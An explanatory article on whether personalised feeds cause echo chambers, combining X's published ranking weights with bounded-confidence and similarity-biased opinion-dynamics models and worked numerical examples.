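# Do personalised feeds create echo chambers? What bounded-confidence and stubborn-agent opinion models predict

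## What a ranked feed does and how opinion models describe it

A personalised feed is a list of posts that a social media platform selects and orders separately for each user, using software called a recommender. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X all open on a personalised feed by default, and they rank posts largely by engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click, like, share or reply. Critics have argued since the early 2010s that recommenders surround people with opinions they already hold and so divide societies. Researchers have examined this claim with experiments and audits on real platforms, and with opinion models, which represent each person's view as a number that changes when the person encounters other views. With a model, researchers can simulate a population for thousands of rounds and change one rule while keeping everything else fixed, which is rarely possible on a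 live platform. However, the results depend on assumptions about how people respond to what they see.

### The feed as a loop

The For You feed on X (formerly Twitter) is unusually well documented because the company has published large parts of its code, first in 2023 and most fully in August 2026. Each time a user opens the feed, the recommender assembles a pool of candidate posts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found that the pool held about 1,700 posts in the 2025 version of the code. Some came from accounts the user follows, and others came from accounts the user does not follow but which matched a model of the user's interests. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that draws on an AI-assisted reading of the code, reports that in the August 2026 version the pool holds a few thousand posts, of which the user sees 35.

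A neural network then estimates how likely the user is to react to each candidate post in each of about sixty ways, such as liking, replying to, sharing or reporting it. The recommender combines these estimates into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. The user reacts to a few posts and ignores the others. Those reactions join the user's history, which shapes the next pool of candidates and the next predictions.

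This last step makes the feed a loop. Users can react only to posts in their feed, so the history contains no data on how they would have responded to the posts left out.

### A published ranking formula

The score itself is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here each p is the predicted probability that this viewer will react in a certain way, and each w is the weight X gives that reaction. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report on the August release, lists the main weights.

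| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening the post | 0.4 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights multiply probabilities, not counts. Some early readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, so X's engineers added a note to the code to correct them. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so it needs a large weight to have a noticeable effect on the sum.

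Suppose, as an invented example, that a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a joke, a 1 per cent chance of replying to it and a 0.1 per cent chance of tapping "not interested". The joke scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 − 43.2 × 0.001, or about 0.11. A post that invites an argument might have a 4 per cent chance of a like, a 6 per cent chance of a reply and a 0.2 per cent chance of "not interested", which gives about 0.23. The formula ranks this post above the joke, although the user is five times as likely to like the joke.

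None of these weights depends on the opinion in the post or the viewer's own opinion. The feed favours posts that users agree with only to the extent that users react more to those posts. If users reply more often to opponents than to allies, the same formula may show them more opponents. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a study in which X's feed treated outrage as interest and showed users more of what outraged them. Many opinion models assume that a feed favours views close to the user's own, but under this formula that depends on the user's behaviour.

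After computing the sum, the recommender multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, lowers the score of each additional post by the same author, and accepts a slightly lower total score to make the posts more varied. These steps limit repeated authors and near-identical posts, but they do not balance opinions.

The exact weights change often. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that a reply carried a weight of 13.5 in the 2023 release. Mick, in *X AI Algorithm Update*, one user's AI-assisted reading of a later release, put the weight of a like at 0.708 in late November 2026. Such changes may matter less than they appear to. When Li and Gao applied the August weights in a simulation of X's feed, built on posts about the 2024 US election, the order of posts had a rank correlation of 0.995 with the order under the 2023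 weights. This gives some support to models that replace the list of weights with a single rule that ranks a post higher when the user is more likely to react to it. Bekavac and Mayer note a more basic limit, which is that outsiders cannot confirm that a platform runs the code it publishes.

### Opinions as numbers, influence as averaging

Opinion models leave out nearly all of how a ranked feed works. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, survey the field using a framework in which people are points in a network, each person holds an opinion, and a rule updates the opinions at each step. Some models allow only two opinions, for and against. Others use a continuous scale, where 0 might mean complete opposition to a carbon tax and 1 complete support.

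The simplest continuous model bears the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot, who set it out in 1974. In each round, every person adopts a weighted average of the opinions they hear, their own included:

xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that i gives to j. Each person's shares are zero or positive and add up to 1.

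Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe start with opinions of 0, 0.2 and 1, respectively. Ana and Chloe each give half their attention to their own opinion and half to Ben's. Ben gives half to his own and a quarter to each of the others'.

| Round | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Gap between Ana and Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.35 | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.2875 | 0.35 | 0.4125 | 0.125 |

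The gap halves every round, and after ten rounds it is below 0.001. All three end at 0.35. The plain average of their starting opinions is 0.4, but Ben's counts double because both of the others listen to him. The opinion they agree on therefore depends on each person's position in the network.

The same thing happens in any network where each person can reach every other through some chain of influence and everyone keeps some weight on their own view. An average always lies within the range of its inputs, so the highest opinion cannot rise and the lowest cannot fall. After enough rounds, influence has travelled along every chain, and each person's opinion includes at least a small share δ of every other person's earlier opinion. The highest opinion has then fallen by at least δ times the old range, and the lowest has risen by at least as much. This repeats, so the range keeps shrinking by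 at least a fixed proportion and tends to zero.

This result makes echo chambers hard to explain, because disagreement lasts only if the feed cuts the link between people altogether. If two people each give the other a quarter of their attention, their disagreement halves in one round. If a feed cuts that share to 1 per cent, the disagreement shrinks by only 2 per cent a round and takes about 35 rounds to halve, but it still disappears in the end. In the three-person example, if Ben and Chloe stop hearing each other and Ben splits his attention equally between himself and Ana, Ana and Ben settle at 0.1 while Chloe stays at 1.

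Real populations do not reach consensus on contested issues, so DeGroot's model serves only as a baseline. The two main families of opinion models each add a reason for disagreement to last. In bounded-confidence models, people do not influence each other when their views differ by more than a threshold. In stubborn-agent models, people have an innate opinion that keeps pulling them back.

### Echo chambers, filter bubbles, polarisation and diversity

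Studies of feeds often seem to disagree because they measure different things. An echo chamber is a state in which people mostly meet opinions close to their own, whatever the cause. Someone who talks politics only with like-minded workmates is in one, even if no software is involved. A filter bubble is an echo chamber caused by the recommender's selection. Eli Pariser, an American internet activist, named it in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. He described how conservative friends he had deliberately kept on Facebook disappeared from his feed because he clicked more often on links from his liberal friends. Data showing that people mostly see posts they agree with can establish an echo chamber, but not whether the recommender caused it.

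Two other terms describe the opinions people hold rather than the posts they see. Fragmentation means that a population splits into separate clusters that no longer influence each other, as when Chloe lost contact with Ben. Polarisation, in the models, is the spread of opinions, usually measured as variance. The two can move in opposite directions. Five equal clusters at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have a variance of 0.08. Two equal clusters at 0 and 1 are less fragmented, but their variance is 0.25, the highest possible on this scale. Surveys often measure affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other party. A voter can move towards the centre on taxes while coming to despise the other side, and a model with one opinion per person cannot represent that.

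Within-user diversity is the range of views or topics that one person sees, and across-user diversity is how much feeds or opinions differ between people. The table shows three invented feeds, each with four posts, for a user whose opinion is 0.2 and another whose opinion is 0.8.

| Feed | Posts for the user at 0.2 | Posts for the user at 0.8 | Range within each feed | Gap between the feeds' averages |
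|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Personalised | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| One-sided for all | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |

Measuring within-user diversity would show that the personalised and one-sided feeds are equally narrow, while measuring across-user diversity would show no difference between the one-sided and mixed feeds. Only the personalised feed puts both users in a filter bubble, because the one-sided feed shows the user at 0.2 only opposing views.

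Real feeds can resemble the one-sided case. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared X's For You feed with the chronological Following feed and found that For You amplified right-leaning posts for users of every leaning. The paper interprets this as a general tilt rather than personalisation towards each user's side. Such a tilt may well matter politically, but it works against a filter bubble for left-leaning users.

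### Four choices in every model of a feed

To put a feed into an opinion model, a researcher has to settle four matters:

1. What the feed shows. The rule may be random, chronological, or based on similarity or predicted engagement.
2. What the user clicks. Some models have no clicks at all. In others the chance of a click rises as the post comes closer to the user's opinion.
3. Which of the posts on display change the user's opinion. All of them may count, or only those the user clicks or finds acceptable.
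4. What the recommender learns. It may learn nothing, know the user's opinion exactly, or infer it from clicks.

*Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation* (Perra and Rocha, 2018) uses a simple model of a feed. Users hold opinion A or opinion B, and the feed shows each user at most 20 of the posts that friends have sent. The model has no clicks, and every displayed post counts equally, so a user whose feed is 70 per cent B adopts B with probability 0.7. The recommender has access to each user's exact current opinion. Starting from 20 per cent A and 80 per cent B, random and chronological feeds left the shares unchanged, but a feed that put posts matching the user's opinion first cut A to between 6 and 9 per cent within 500 steps. Users who held B had enough B posts around them to fill the whole feed, so they stopped seeing A and could not change their minds. When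 the two opinions started level, the same feed left the overall shares level, so the result depends on the starting balance as well as the filter.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) instead keeps the first two choices separate. Its chronological feed shows users each followed account in proportion to how much that account posts. The data do not record whom a user follows, so an account counts as followed if the user engaged with it in the preceding period. This leaves out accounts that people follow and read without engaging with, which makes data on reactions a poor substitute for data on exposure.

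The third choice is the hardest to check against data, and the model's predictions depend heavily on it. Suppose a user at 0.4 sees posts at 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, clicks only the first two, and then moves halfway towards the average of the posts that have influence. If all four posts count, the average is 0.65 and the user moves to 0.525. If only the clicked posts count, the average is 0.4 and the user stays put. The feed and the clicks are identical in both cases, so the recommender will respond in the same way, by offering more posts near 0.4 next time. This narrows the feed in both cases, but it removes an influence only in the first, where the unclicked posts had been changing the user's opinion. The first user is passive, in that every post shown has an effect, while the second is active, because the user's own choices alter which posts have influence.

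Whether personalised ranking creates echo chambers depends on a feedback loop. The recommender chooses posts based on users' past reactions, those reactions depend on users' opinions, and some of the posts influence those opinions. The models can show whether this loop leaves people seeing only views like their own, whether it splits a population or drives it further apart, and whether either outcome still occurs when users are not influenced by everything the feed shows them.

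## Bounded confidence: people who listen only to nearby opinions

In 1964, ten years before DeGroot set out his model, the American psychologist Robert Abelson also found that averaging ends in consensus, and asked "what on earth one must assume" to explain communities that stay divided. He showed that people reach consensus even if they influence each other less the more they disagree (Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz, *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models*, 2016). Bounded-confidence models therefore assume that people have no influence on each other once their opinions differ by more than a confidence threshold, written ε.

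### Meeting in pairs, or averaging all at once

Two groups of researchers arrived at this idea independently around 2000. In the model of Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, set out in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (2000), two people meet at random. If their opinions differ by no more than ε, each moves towards the other by a fraction μ of the gap:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ(xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t))

xⱼ(t+1) = xⱼ(t) + μ(xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t))

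If the gap between two people's opinions is larger than ε, neither opinion changes. Otherwise, each person moves toward the other by a fraction μ of the gap, where μ lies between 0 and 0.5. With μ = 0.25, people at 0.3 and 0.5 move to 0.35 and 0.45, and with μ = 0.5 both move to 0.4. Deffuant and colleagues justify the threshold by supposing that people whose opinions are too far apart do not bother to discuss them, perhaps because they do not understand each other or have conflicting interests.

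Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (2002), instead update everyone at once. Each person moves to the plain average of all opinions within ε of their own:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1/nᵢ) × (sum of xⱼ(t) over all j with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε)

Here nᵢ is the number of people within i's range, including i. This is DeGroot's averaging, except that the shares of attention depend on the opinions and so change from round to round. The matrix methods that solve DeGroot's model no longer work, so researchers rely mostly on simulation.

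Suppose four people hold opinions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 and follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule.

| Threshold | Round | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| ε = 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| ε = 0.25 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| ε = 0.45 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| ε = 0.45 | 2 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

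With ε = 0.25, nobody is close enough to influence the person at 0.9, whose opinion never changes. The other three converge on 0.3, so the population ends in two clusters. With ε = 0.45, the person at 0.5 hears everyone and the person at 0.9 hears the person at 0.5. After one round all four are within 0.4 of each other, so in the next round they all adopt the same average.

That average is 0.4375, although the starting opinions average 0.45. In Deffuant's model the average never changes, because the two people in a meeting move by equal amounts in opposite directions. In the Hegselmann-Krause model it can change, because a person may listen to someone who listens to many more people.

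### How many clusters form

When opinions start out evenly spread, clusters form from the ends of the scale inwards. In the Hegselmann-Krause model with ε = 0.1, a person at 0.5 hears equally many opinions above and below, so they do not move. A person at 0 hears only opinions between 0 and 0.1, and moves to about 0.05. People near each end therefore form a cluster. Each cluster draws in people within ε of it, and the stretch beyond empties, eventually leaving a gap wider than ε.

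Deffuant and colleagues turned this into a rule of thumb for their own model. Each cluster draws in people up to about ε away on either side, so neighbouring clusters sit about 2ε apart and the outermost ones about ε from the ends. A scale of length 1 therefore has room for about 1/(2ε) clusters, rounded down. A threshold of 0.1 gives five clusters, 0.2 gives two and 0.3 gives one.

The number of clusters falls gradually from two to one as ε rises. Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization*, ran Deffuant's model with 500 people, 85 times for each setting. When ε was between 0.25 and 0.3, some runs ended in one cluster and others in two, depending on the random starting opinions and meetings. To avoid counting a few stragglers as a full cluster, the researchers used an effective number of clusters, which is the square of the population divided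 by the sum of the squared cluster sizes. Two clusters of 250 people count as 2, while clusters of 450 and 50 count as about 1.2.

Lorenz (2007) surveyed both models in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* and calculated that, in a very large population, one large central cluster forms when ε is above about 0.27 in Deffuant's model and about 0.19 in the Hegselmann-Krause model. Above 0.27, Deffuant's model still leaves tiny clusters near the extremes, which are certain to disappear only when ε reaches 0.5. "Consensus" in this model can therefore mean that nearly everyone agrees, while a few extremists hold opinions too far from the majority's to be influenced by it.

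### Population size, unequal thresholds, noise and softer limits

Sîrbu and colleagues varied the population from 100 to 1,000 people. In larger populations, the change from two clusters to one was more abrupt and happened closer to ε = 0.25. Small populations split more easily, probably because their starting opinions are sparser. Adding people can even restore consensus in the Hegselmann-Krause model. *Consensus Strikes Back in the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Continuous Opinion Dynamics* (Lorenz, 2006) gives an example at ε = 0.17, where a larger population reached consensus and a smaller one did not. After eight rounds, the larger population had formed three big groups with a small group in each gap. The small groups heard the big groups on both sides and slowly drew them together. Such a population looks settled long before it is. In Lorenz's later survey, the slowest case took 21,431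 rounds to settle.

The consensus threshold also depends on how many people each person can hear. Lorenz's survey reports evidence that in the Hegselmann-Krause model the threshold stays near 0.2 only if people's contacts grow in proportion to the population, and otherwise rises to about 0.5. Social media users follow a tiny fraction of all accounts, so the higher figure may apply better to them.

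**Unequal thresholds.** A few open-minded people can reunite a divided population. Lorenz's survey describes a simulation of Deffuant's model in which 192 people had a threshold of 0.2 and eight had a threshold of 0.4. Two large clusters formed at first, but everyone eventually agreed. Even a mixture of 0.11 and 0.22 can produce consensus, though each threshold is too low to do so alone.

However, open-minded people now listen to closed-minded people who do not listen back, so open-minded groups drift towards closed-minded ones, and the final consensus can lie far from the original average. If a few closed-minded people start at the extremes, they can split the centre or draw all of it to one side. In the Hegselmann-Krause model, open-minded people can also get stuck between two closed-minded clusters that they listen to but cannot influence. Greater openness does not always help people reach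 consensus. *When open mindedness hinders consensus* (2020) reports large simulations in which people's thresholds lay between a lower and an upper limit, and consensus could vanish and then return as those limits changed.

Two kinds of random noise have opposite effects on opinion clusters. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues took a population with ε = 0.15, which normally splits into clusters, and gave each person a 0.001 chance of being influenced by someone beyond the threshold. Clusters still formed, but they eventually merged into one. Clusters became stable again when people also replaced their opinion with a random one at a rate of 0.1. People who left one cluster this way later joined another, so gains and losses balanced out. At a rate of 0.5, the randomness prevented clusters from forming.

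The same researchers replaced the sharp threshold with a chance of influence that falls gradually and reaches zero only when two people disagree completely. Without random opinion changes, every population eventually agreed. In the slowest setting this took about 30,000 rounds, and simulations that stopped after 5,000 still showed clusters. Slow convergence may explain why Lorenz's survey reports that earlier smooth versions of Deffuant's model behaved much like the original. Permanent division requires influence to be exactly zero between people whose opinions are far enough apart, which is hard to believe of real people, but very long-lasting division does not.

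### What Hegselmann later corrected

The 2002 analysis suggested that a population changes smoothly from many clusters to few as ε rises. In *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, Hegselmann (2023) says that he and Krause had completely overlooked a crucial feature of their model. The transitions are "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic", as Lorenz had described in 2006. A population that reaches consensus at one threshold can split at a larger one.

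An invented example with eight people shows how this can happen. One person starts at 0, one at 0.4, one at 0.8 and five at 0.84. With ε = 0.42, the person at 0.4 hears the people at 0 and 0.8, stays in the middle, and keeps the two sides connected. All eight end at about 0.71. When people are more open, with ε = 0.45, the person at 0.4 also hears the five people at 0.84 and moves to 0.675 in one round. The person who started at 0 has moved only to 0.2, so the gap between them is 0.475 and they no longer hear each other. The person at 0.2 stays there, while the other seven settle at about 0.76.

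Simulations that try evenly spaced thresholds can miss such reversals, so Hegselmann devised an algorithm that finds every value of ε that makes a difference for a given set of starting opinions. As Molignini explains in *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics* (2025), it first runs the model with ε set to the smallest distance between two neighbouring opinions. The next threshold that matters is the smallest distance, in any round of that run, between two people who were too far apart to hear each other. The algorithm then runs the model at that threshold and repeats the process.

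For the four people at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the algorithm finds just four such values: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

| Threshold | Final opinions |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 (nobody moves) |
| From 0.2 to just under 0.4 | Three people at 0.3, one at 0.9 |
| From 0.4 to just under 0.6 | All at 0.4375 |
| From 0.6 to just under 0.8 | All at about 0.442 |
| 0.8 and above | All at 0.45 |

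All thresholds between two neighbouring values give the same history. When the threshold ε equals one of these values, two people's opinions are at some point exactly ε apart, and a tiny rounding error can put them on the wrong side of the limit. Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot store most decimals exactly, so Hegselmann's method uses exact fractions throughout.

Molignini proved that the list of such values is always finite, and that stretching the opinion scale changes nothing if ε is stretched by the same factor. A threshold of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 is therefore equivalent to 0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1, and thresholds from studies that use different scales can be compared only after conversion.

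Averages over many random starting points, like those of Sîrbu and colleagues, smooth out the reversals. The 1/(2ε) rule holds as a tendency across many populations, but it predicts the outcome for any single population poorly. In simulations of feeds, too, a difference between two single runs may come from the starting opinions rather than the feed.

### Do people have such a threshold?

Laboratory evidence supports a weaker assumption than a strict cutoff. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues cite experiments by Fisher and Lubin in 1958 and by Aronson and colleagues in 1963 as support for the assumption that people influence each other less when their opinions are further apart. Abelson assumed the same decline, which on its own still leads to consensus. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues find it plausible that people's confidence in others is limited, but not that people are never influenced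 by very different views.

Social network data can also be used to look for a threshold. In *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, Luan, Ancona and colleagues (2026) gave each user an opinion score between 0 and 1, then compared the scores of the people each user replied to or followed with those of the same number of randomly chosen people. In the two sets of replies, real contacts covered a narrower range of opinions than random ones, by about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Users' opinions were also closer on average to those of their real contacts, but only by about 0.2 standard deviations.

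A stricter test drew the random contacts from a range of opinions as wide as the user's real one. The percentages below are the shares of users who met each condition. For the first two conditions, chance would give 50 per cent.

| Data | How the researchers scored opinions | Contacts closer on average than random ones | Furthest contact closer than in the random set | User's opinion within the range of their contacts |
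|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in a US politics forum on Reddit, 2018–2020 | Software rated posts from anti-Trump to pro-Trump | 55–58% | 56–60% | 57–60% |
| Replies about vaccination on Italian-language Twitter, March 2021 | Software rated tweets from against to in favour | Similar to Reddit | Similar to Reddit | Under 50% |
| Follows on Twitter, six US political topics | Political leaning of the websites users linked to | Generally over 60% | Generally over 70% | Generally over 80% |

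People tend to interact with others who hold similar opinions, more so when they follow accounts than when they reply to them. But the Reddit figures are only slightly better than chance. A bounded-confidence model centres each person's range on their own opinion, but most users in the vaccination debate held opinions outside the range of the people they replied to. Luan and colleagues attribute this partly to how narrow those ranges were.

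None of these numbers is an estimate of ε, for several reasons:

- The range of a user's contacts shows whom they dealt with, not whom they would have listened to. Someone at 0.4 whose contacts all lie between 0.3 and 0.5 might have been persuaded by a person at 0.7 but never met one.
- A reply can be an attack. Luan and colleagues could not separate hostile replies from friendly ones, so some contacts that look accepted may be people the user rejected.
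- The recommender influences whom users come across. A narrow range may reflect the feed, the user's own preferences or both. Luan and colleagues consider it plausible that algorithms amplify existing preferences, but their data cannot settle the matter.
- The scores are estimates based on posts and links. Averaging many posts into one score can hide how much a person's views vary.
- The data show connections at one time, not opinions changing in response to others. Luan and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to test the updating rule on the Reddit data found only limited support for it.

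The statistics are not the main obstacle. *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (2025) reports tests on simulated data, where the true threshold was known. With the value of μ also given, the estimate of ε was off by only about 0.001 even in a population of ten. In a simulation, researchers know who met whom and what both people thought before and after, which platforms almost never reveal. Even a record of every post a user was shown would not say which ones the user noticed. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026) tackles this gap by fitting several influence curves to data in which attention is hidden. One of the curves has a soft threshold:

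k(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(d² − r²)))

Here d is the distance between two opinions, r is the distance at which influence has fallen to half, and s sets how sharply it falls. With r = 0.2 and s = 100, influence is about 0.95 at a distance of 0.1, 0.5 at 0.2 and 0.007 at 0.3. When s is close to zero, distance hardly matters and the model behaves like DeGroot's. The fitting procedure also allows s to be negative, which would mean that influence grows with distance, so the fitted result could contradict bounded confidence.

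### Division without a recommender

Neither classic model contains a feed that filters what people encounter. In Deffuant's model any two people are equally likely to meet, and in the Hegselmann-Krause model everyone has access to every opinion but disregards those that differ from their own by more than ε. Populations with low thresholds still split. Deffuant and colleagues stress that this happens even when people have the same interests and the same experience of the world.

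Suppose Deffuant's model has ended in two equal clusters. About half of all meetings are still between people from different clusters, but these meetings change nobody's mind. The population is fragmented, yet nobody is in an echo chamber, because people keep meeting opposing views. So a divided population on a platform is not, by itself, evidence that the recommender divided it. Showing people more opposing posts would not help either if those posts lie beyond their thresholds. Luan and colleagues suggest showing users posts near the edge of the range they already accept.

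The split occurs because users choose to disregard distant opinions. In this sense, people in these models are already active users, although they cannot choose whom they meet, follow or leave.

A recommender can still matter, because the order of meetings can decide the outcome. Suppose four people hold opinions of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, with ε = 0.5 and μ = 0.5. If the people at 0 and 0.3 meet, and those at 0.6 and 0.9 meet, one pair ends up at 0.15 and the other at 0.75. The gap of 0.6 is larger than ε, so the split is permanent. If instead the people at 0.3 and 0.6 meet first, both move to 0.45. One of them then meets the person at 0 and the other meets the person at 0.9, which leaves one pair at 0.225 and the other at 0.675. The gap is now 0.45, so all four can still influence each other, and they end up agreeing on 0.45.

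According to Lorenz's survey, someone who controls who meets whom, and when, can enforce or prevent consensus over a wide range of thresholds. A feed has some of that control, and one with a similarity bias tends to bring together people whose opinions are already closest, as in the meeting order that produced the split.

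## Feeds that favour like-minded people and accounts

Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, gave Deffuant's model a feed with a similarity bias by changing only who meets whom. The paper is the published version of their 2018 study, with 100 runs per setting instead of 85. Two people within ε of each other still move to the midpoint of their opinions, but the recommender now arranges the meetings. For each person i, it picks a partner j with probability

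pᵢ(j) = dᵢⱼ^(−γ) / (sum of dᵢₖ^(−γ) over everyone k other than i)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two opinions and γ is the similarity bias. The rule treats any distance below 0.0001 as 0.0001 to avoid division by zero. Suppose the recommender has three candidates, at distances of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3 from the user.

| Similarity bias γ | Candidate at 0.01 | Candidate at 0.1 | Candidate at 0.3 |
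|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 21% | 12% |
| 1 | 88% | 9% | 3% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Distant people outnumber close ones in a whole population, which weakens the bias. If 500 people are spread evenly over the scale, someone at 0.5 has 40 per cent of their meetings with people more than 0.3 away when γ is 0, about 8 per cent when γ is 1 and about 1 per cent when γ is 1.6.

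### More clusters, and slower agreement

A feed's bias towards like-minded people can split a population into more opinion clusters or, under different conditions, delay agreement. More clusters appear only when people's confidence thresholds are fairly low, as the results for 500 people with evenly spread starting opinions show.

| Threshold ε | Without bias | As the bias grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Two clusters | The average rises towards three |
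| 0.32 | One cluster | Splits begin before γ = 1, and the average is close to two at γ = 1.6 |
| 0.35 | One cluster | Extra clusters appear from γ of about 1.3 |
| Above 0.4 | One cluster | Always one cluster, but it takes longer to form |

At thresholds of about 0.3 to 0.4, a biased feed divides people who would otherwise have agreed, because people near each end of the scale settle on a shared opinion before they have met many people near the middle. Near the boundary between agreement and division, the outcome depends on chance. With ε = 0.32 and γ = 1.1, two clusters merged in some runs and stayed apart permanently in others.

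The limit of 0.4 applies to people who start with evenly spread opinions. Sîrbu and colleagues also started some populations with a gap in opinions around 0.5, as on an issue that already divides people. These populations needed a higher threshold to reach consensus even without a bias, and the required threshold moved towards 1 as γ grew. A similarity bias can therefore preserve an existing division even among people open-minded enough to reach consensus from evenly spread opinions.

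Agreement is slower at every threshold, including ε = 1, where everyone can influence everyone. Opinions still reach consensus in that case, but only after many clusters have coexisted for a long time. At ε = 0.4, the time until opinions settled grew roughly as exp(γ^3.4). By this formula, a bias of γ = 0.5 lengthens the process by only 10 per cent, while a bias of 1 multiplies the time by 2.7, a bias of 1.3 by 11, and a bias of 1.6 by 140.

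The delay arises because a meeting reduces disagreement in proportion to the distance between the two people's opinions, and the bias favours pairs who are already close. The delay grows once groups have formed. Suppose 500 people are in two equal, tight groups at 0.35 and 0.65, with ε = 0.4. Without the bias, about half of all meetings are between the groups, but with γ = 1 only about one in 3,000 is.

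Sîrbu and colleagues conclude that even a weak bias hinders consensus in practice, because real populations do not have unlimited time. Their curve supports this for a strong bias but hardly for a weak one. The model's rounds have no fixed length in real time, so the delay also depends on what a meeting represents. At γ = 1.6 the curve gives about 4,900 rounds, and in each round the recommender arranges an average of one meeting per person. That many meetings would take seven weeks for someone who reads 100 influential posts a day, but more than 13 years for someone who has one serious exchange a day.

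The model also assumes that the recommender knows every opinion exactly and selects by closeness alone, whereas X's published formula has no term for closeness. It assumes too that influence always draws people's opinions together. Sîrbu and colleagues point out that if people also move away from opinions they dislike, a feed that keeps opponents apart could reduce disagreement and help consensus. Mäs and Bischofberger likewise found that whether personalisation fosters polarisation depends largely on the opinion model, according to the review in *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*.

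### Stubborn media outlets in a biased feed

Everyone in this model compromises. *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments* (Pansanella, Sîrbu and colleagues, 2023) added media outlets as fully stubborn agents, whose opinions never change. After two people meet, there is a set probability that the person for whom the recommender chose a partner also encounters an outlet. If the outlet's opinion is within ε of the person's own, the person moves halfway towards it. The simulations had 100 people.

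When a single outlet promoted the extreme opinion 0 and there was no similarity bias, the most open-minded populations were the easiest to sway. With ε at 0.5 or above, everyone ended up at 0. At lower thresholds the outlet won over only part of the population, and it won over the most people when it broadcast at low or intermediate frequencies. Frequent messages moved people with nearby opinions to 0 so quickly that these people stopped influencing those with more distant opinions, whom they might otherwise have brought along.

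A similarity bias reduced the outlet's following and allowed a cluster of opponents to survive. Pansanella and colleagues therefore describe the biased feed as "a partial protector" against a single extremist outlet. They explain that the bias affects the choice of outlet only when there are at least two, so a single outlet reaches everyone equally often, whatever the value of γ. The protection in the model therefore does not come from hiding the propaganda from people who disagree with it.

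The protection comes from a change in who meets whom. If ε is 0.4, a person with an opinion of 0.55 is out of the outlet's reach. If they meet someone at 0.2, both move to 0.375, which is within reach, and the outlet's next message takes the first person to about 0.19. A biased feed makes this meeting less likely, so fewer people relay the propaganda to those it cannot reach directly. A real recommender would also filter the outlet's own posts, which might shield its opponents further but would show its sympathisers more of them.

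The same mechanism also weakens the influence of a single outlet with a moderate message. When the outlet promoted the opinion 0.5, most people gathered around it, but a similarity bias kept people with more extreme opinions from meeting this majority. The groups at the extremes grew and eventually broke up into smaller ones.

With outlets at both 0.05 and 0.95, a stronger bias left more people in the middle and fewer in the two extreme groups, although the middle split into several small clusters. The more open-minded people were, the stronger the bias had to be to preserve the middle. Adding a third outlet at 0.5 made some open-minded people's opinions unstable. With ε = 0.4, anyone between 0.1 and 0.45 is within reach of both the moderate outlet and the outlet at 0.05, so their opinion keeps moving back and forth. A strong bias lets their opinions settle because they rarely encounter the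 more distant outlet.

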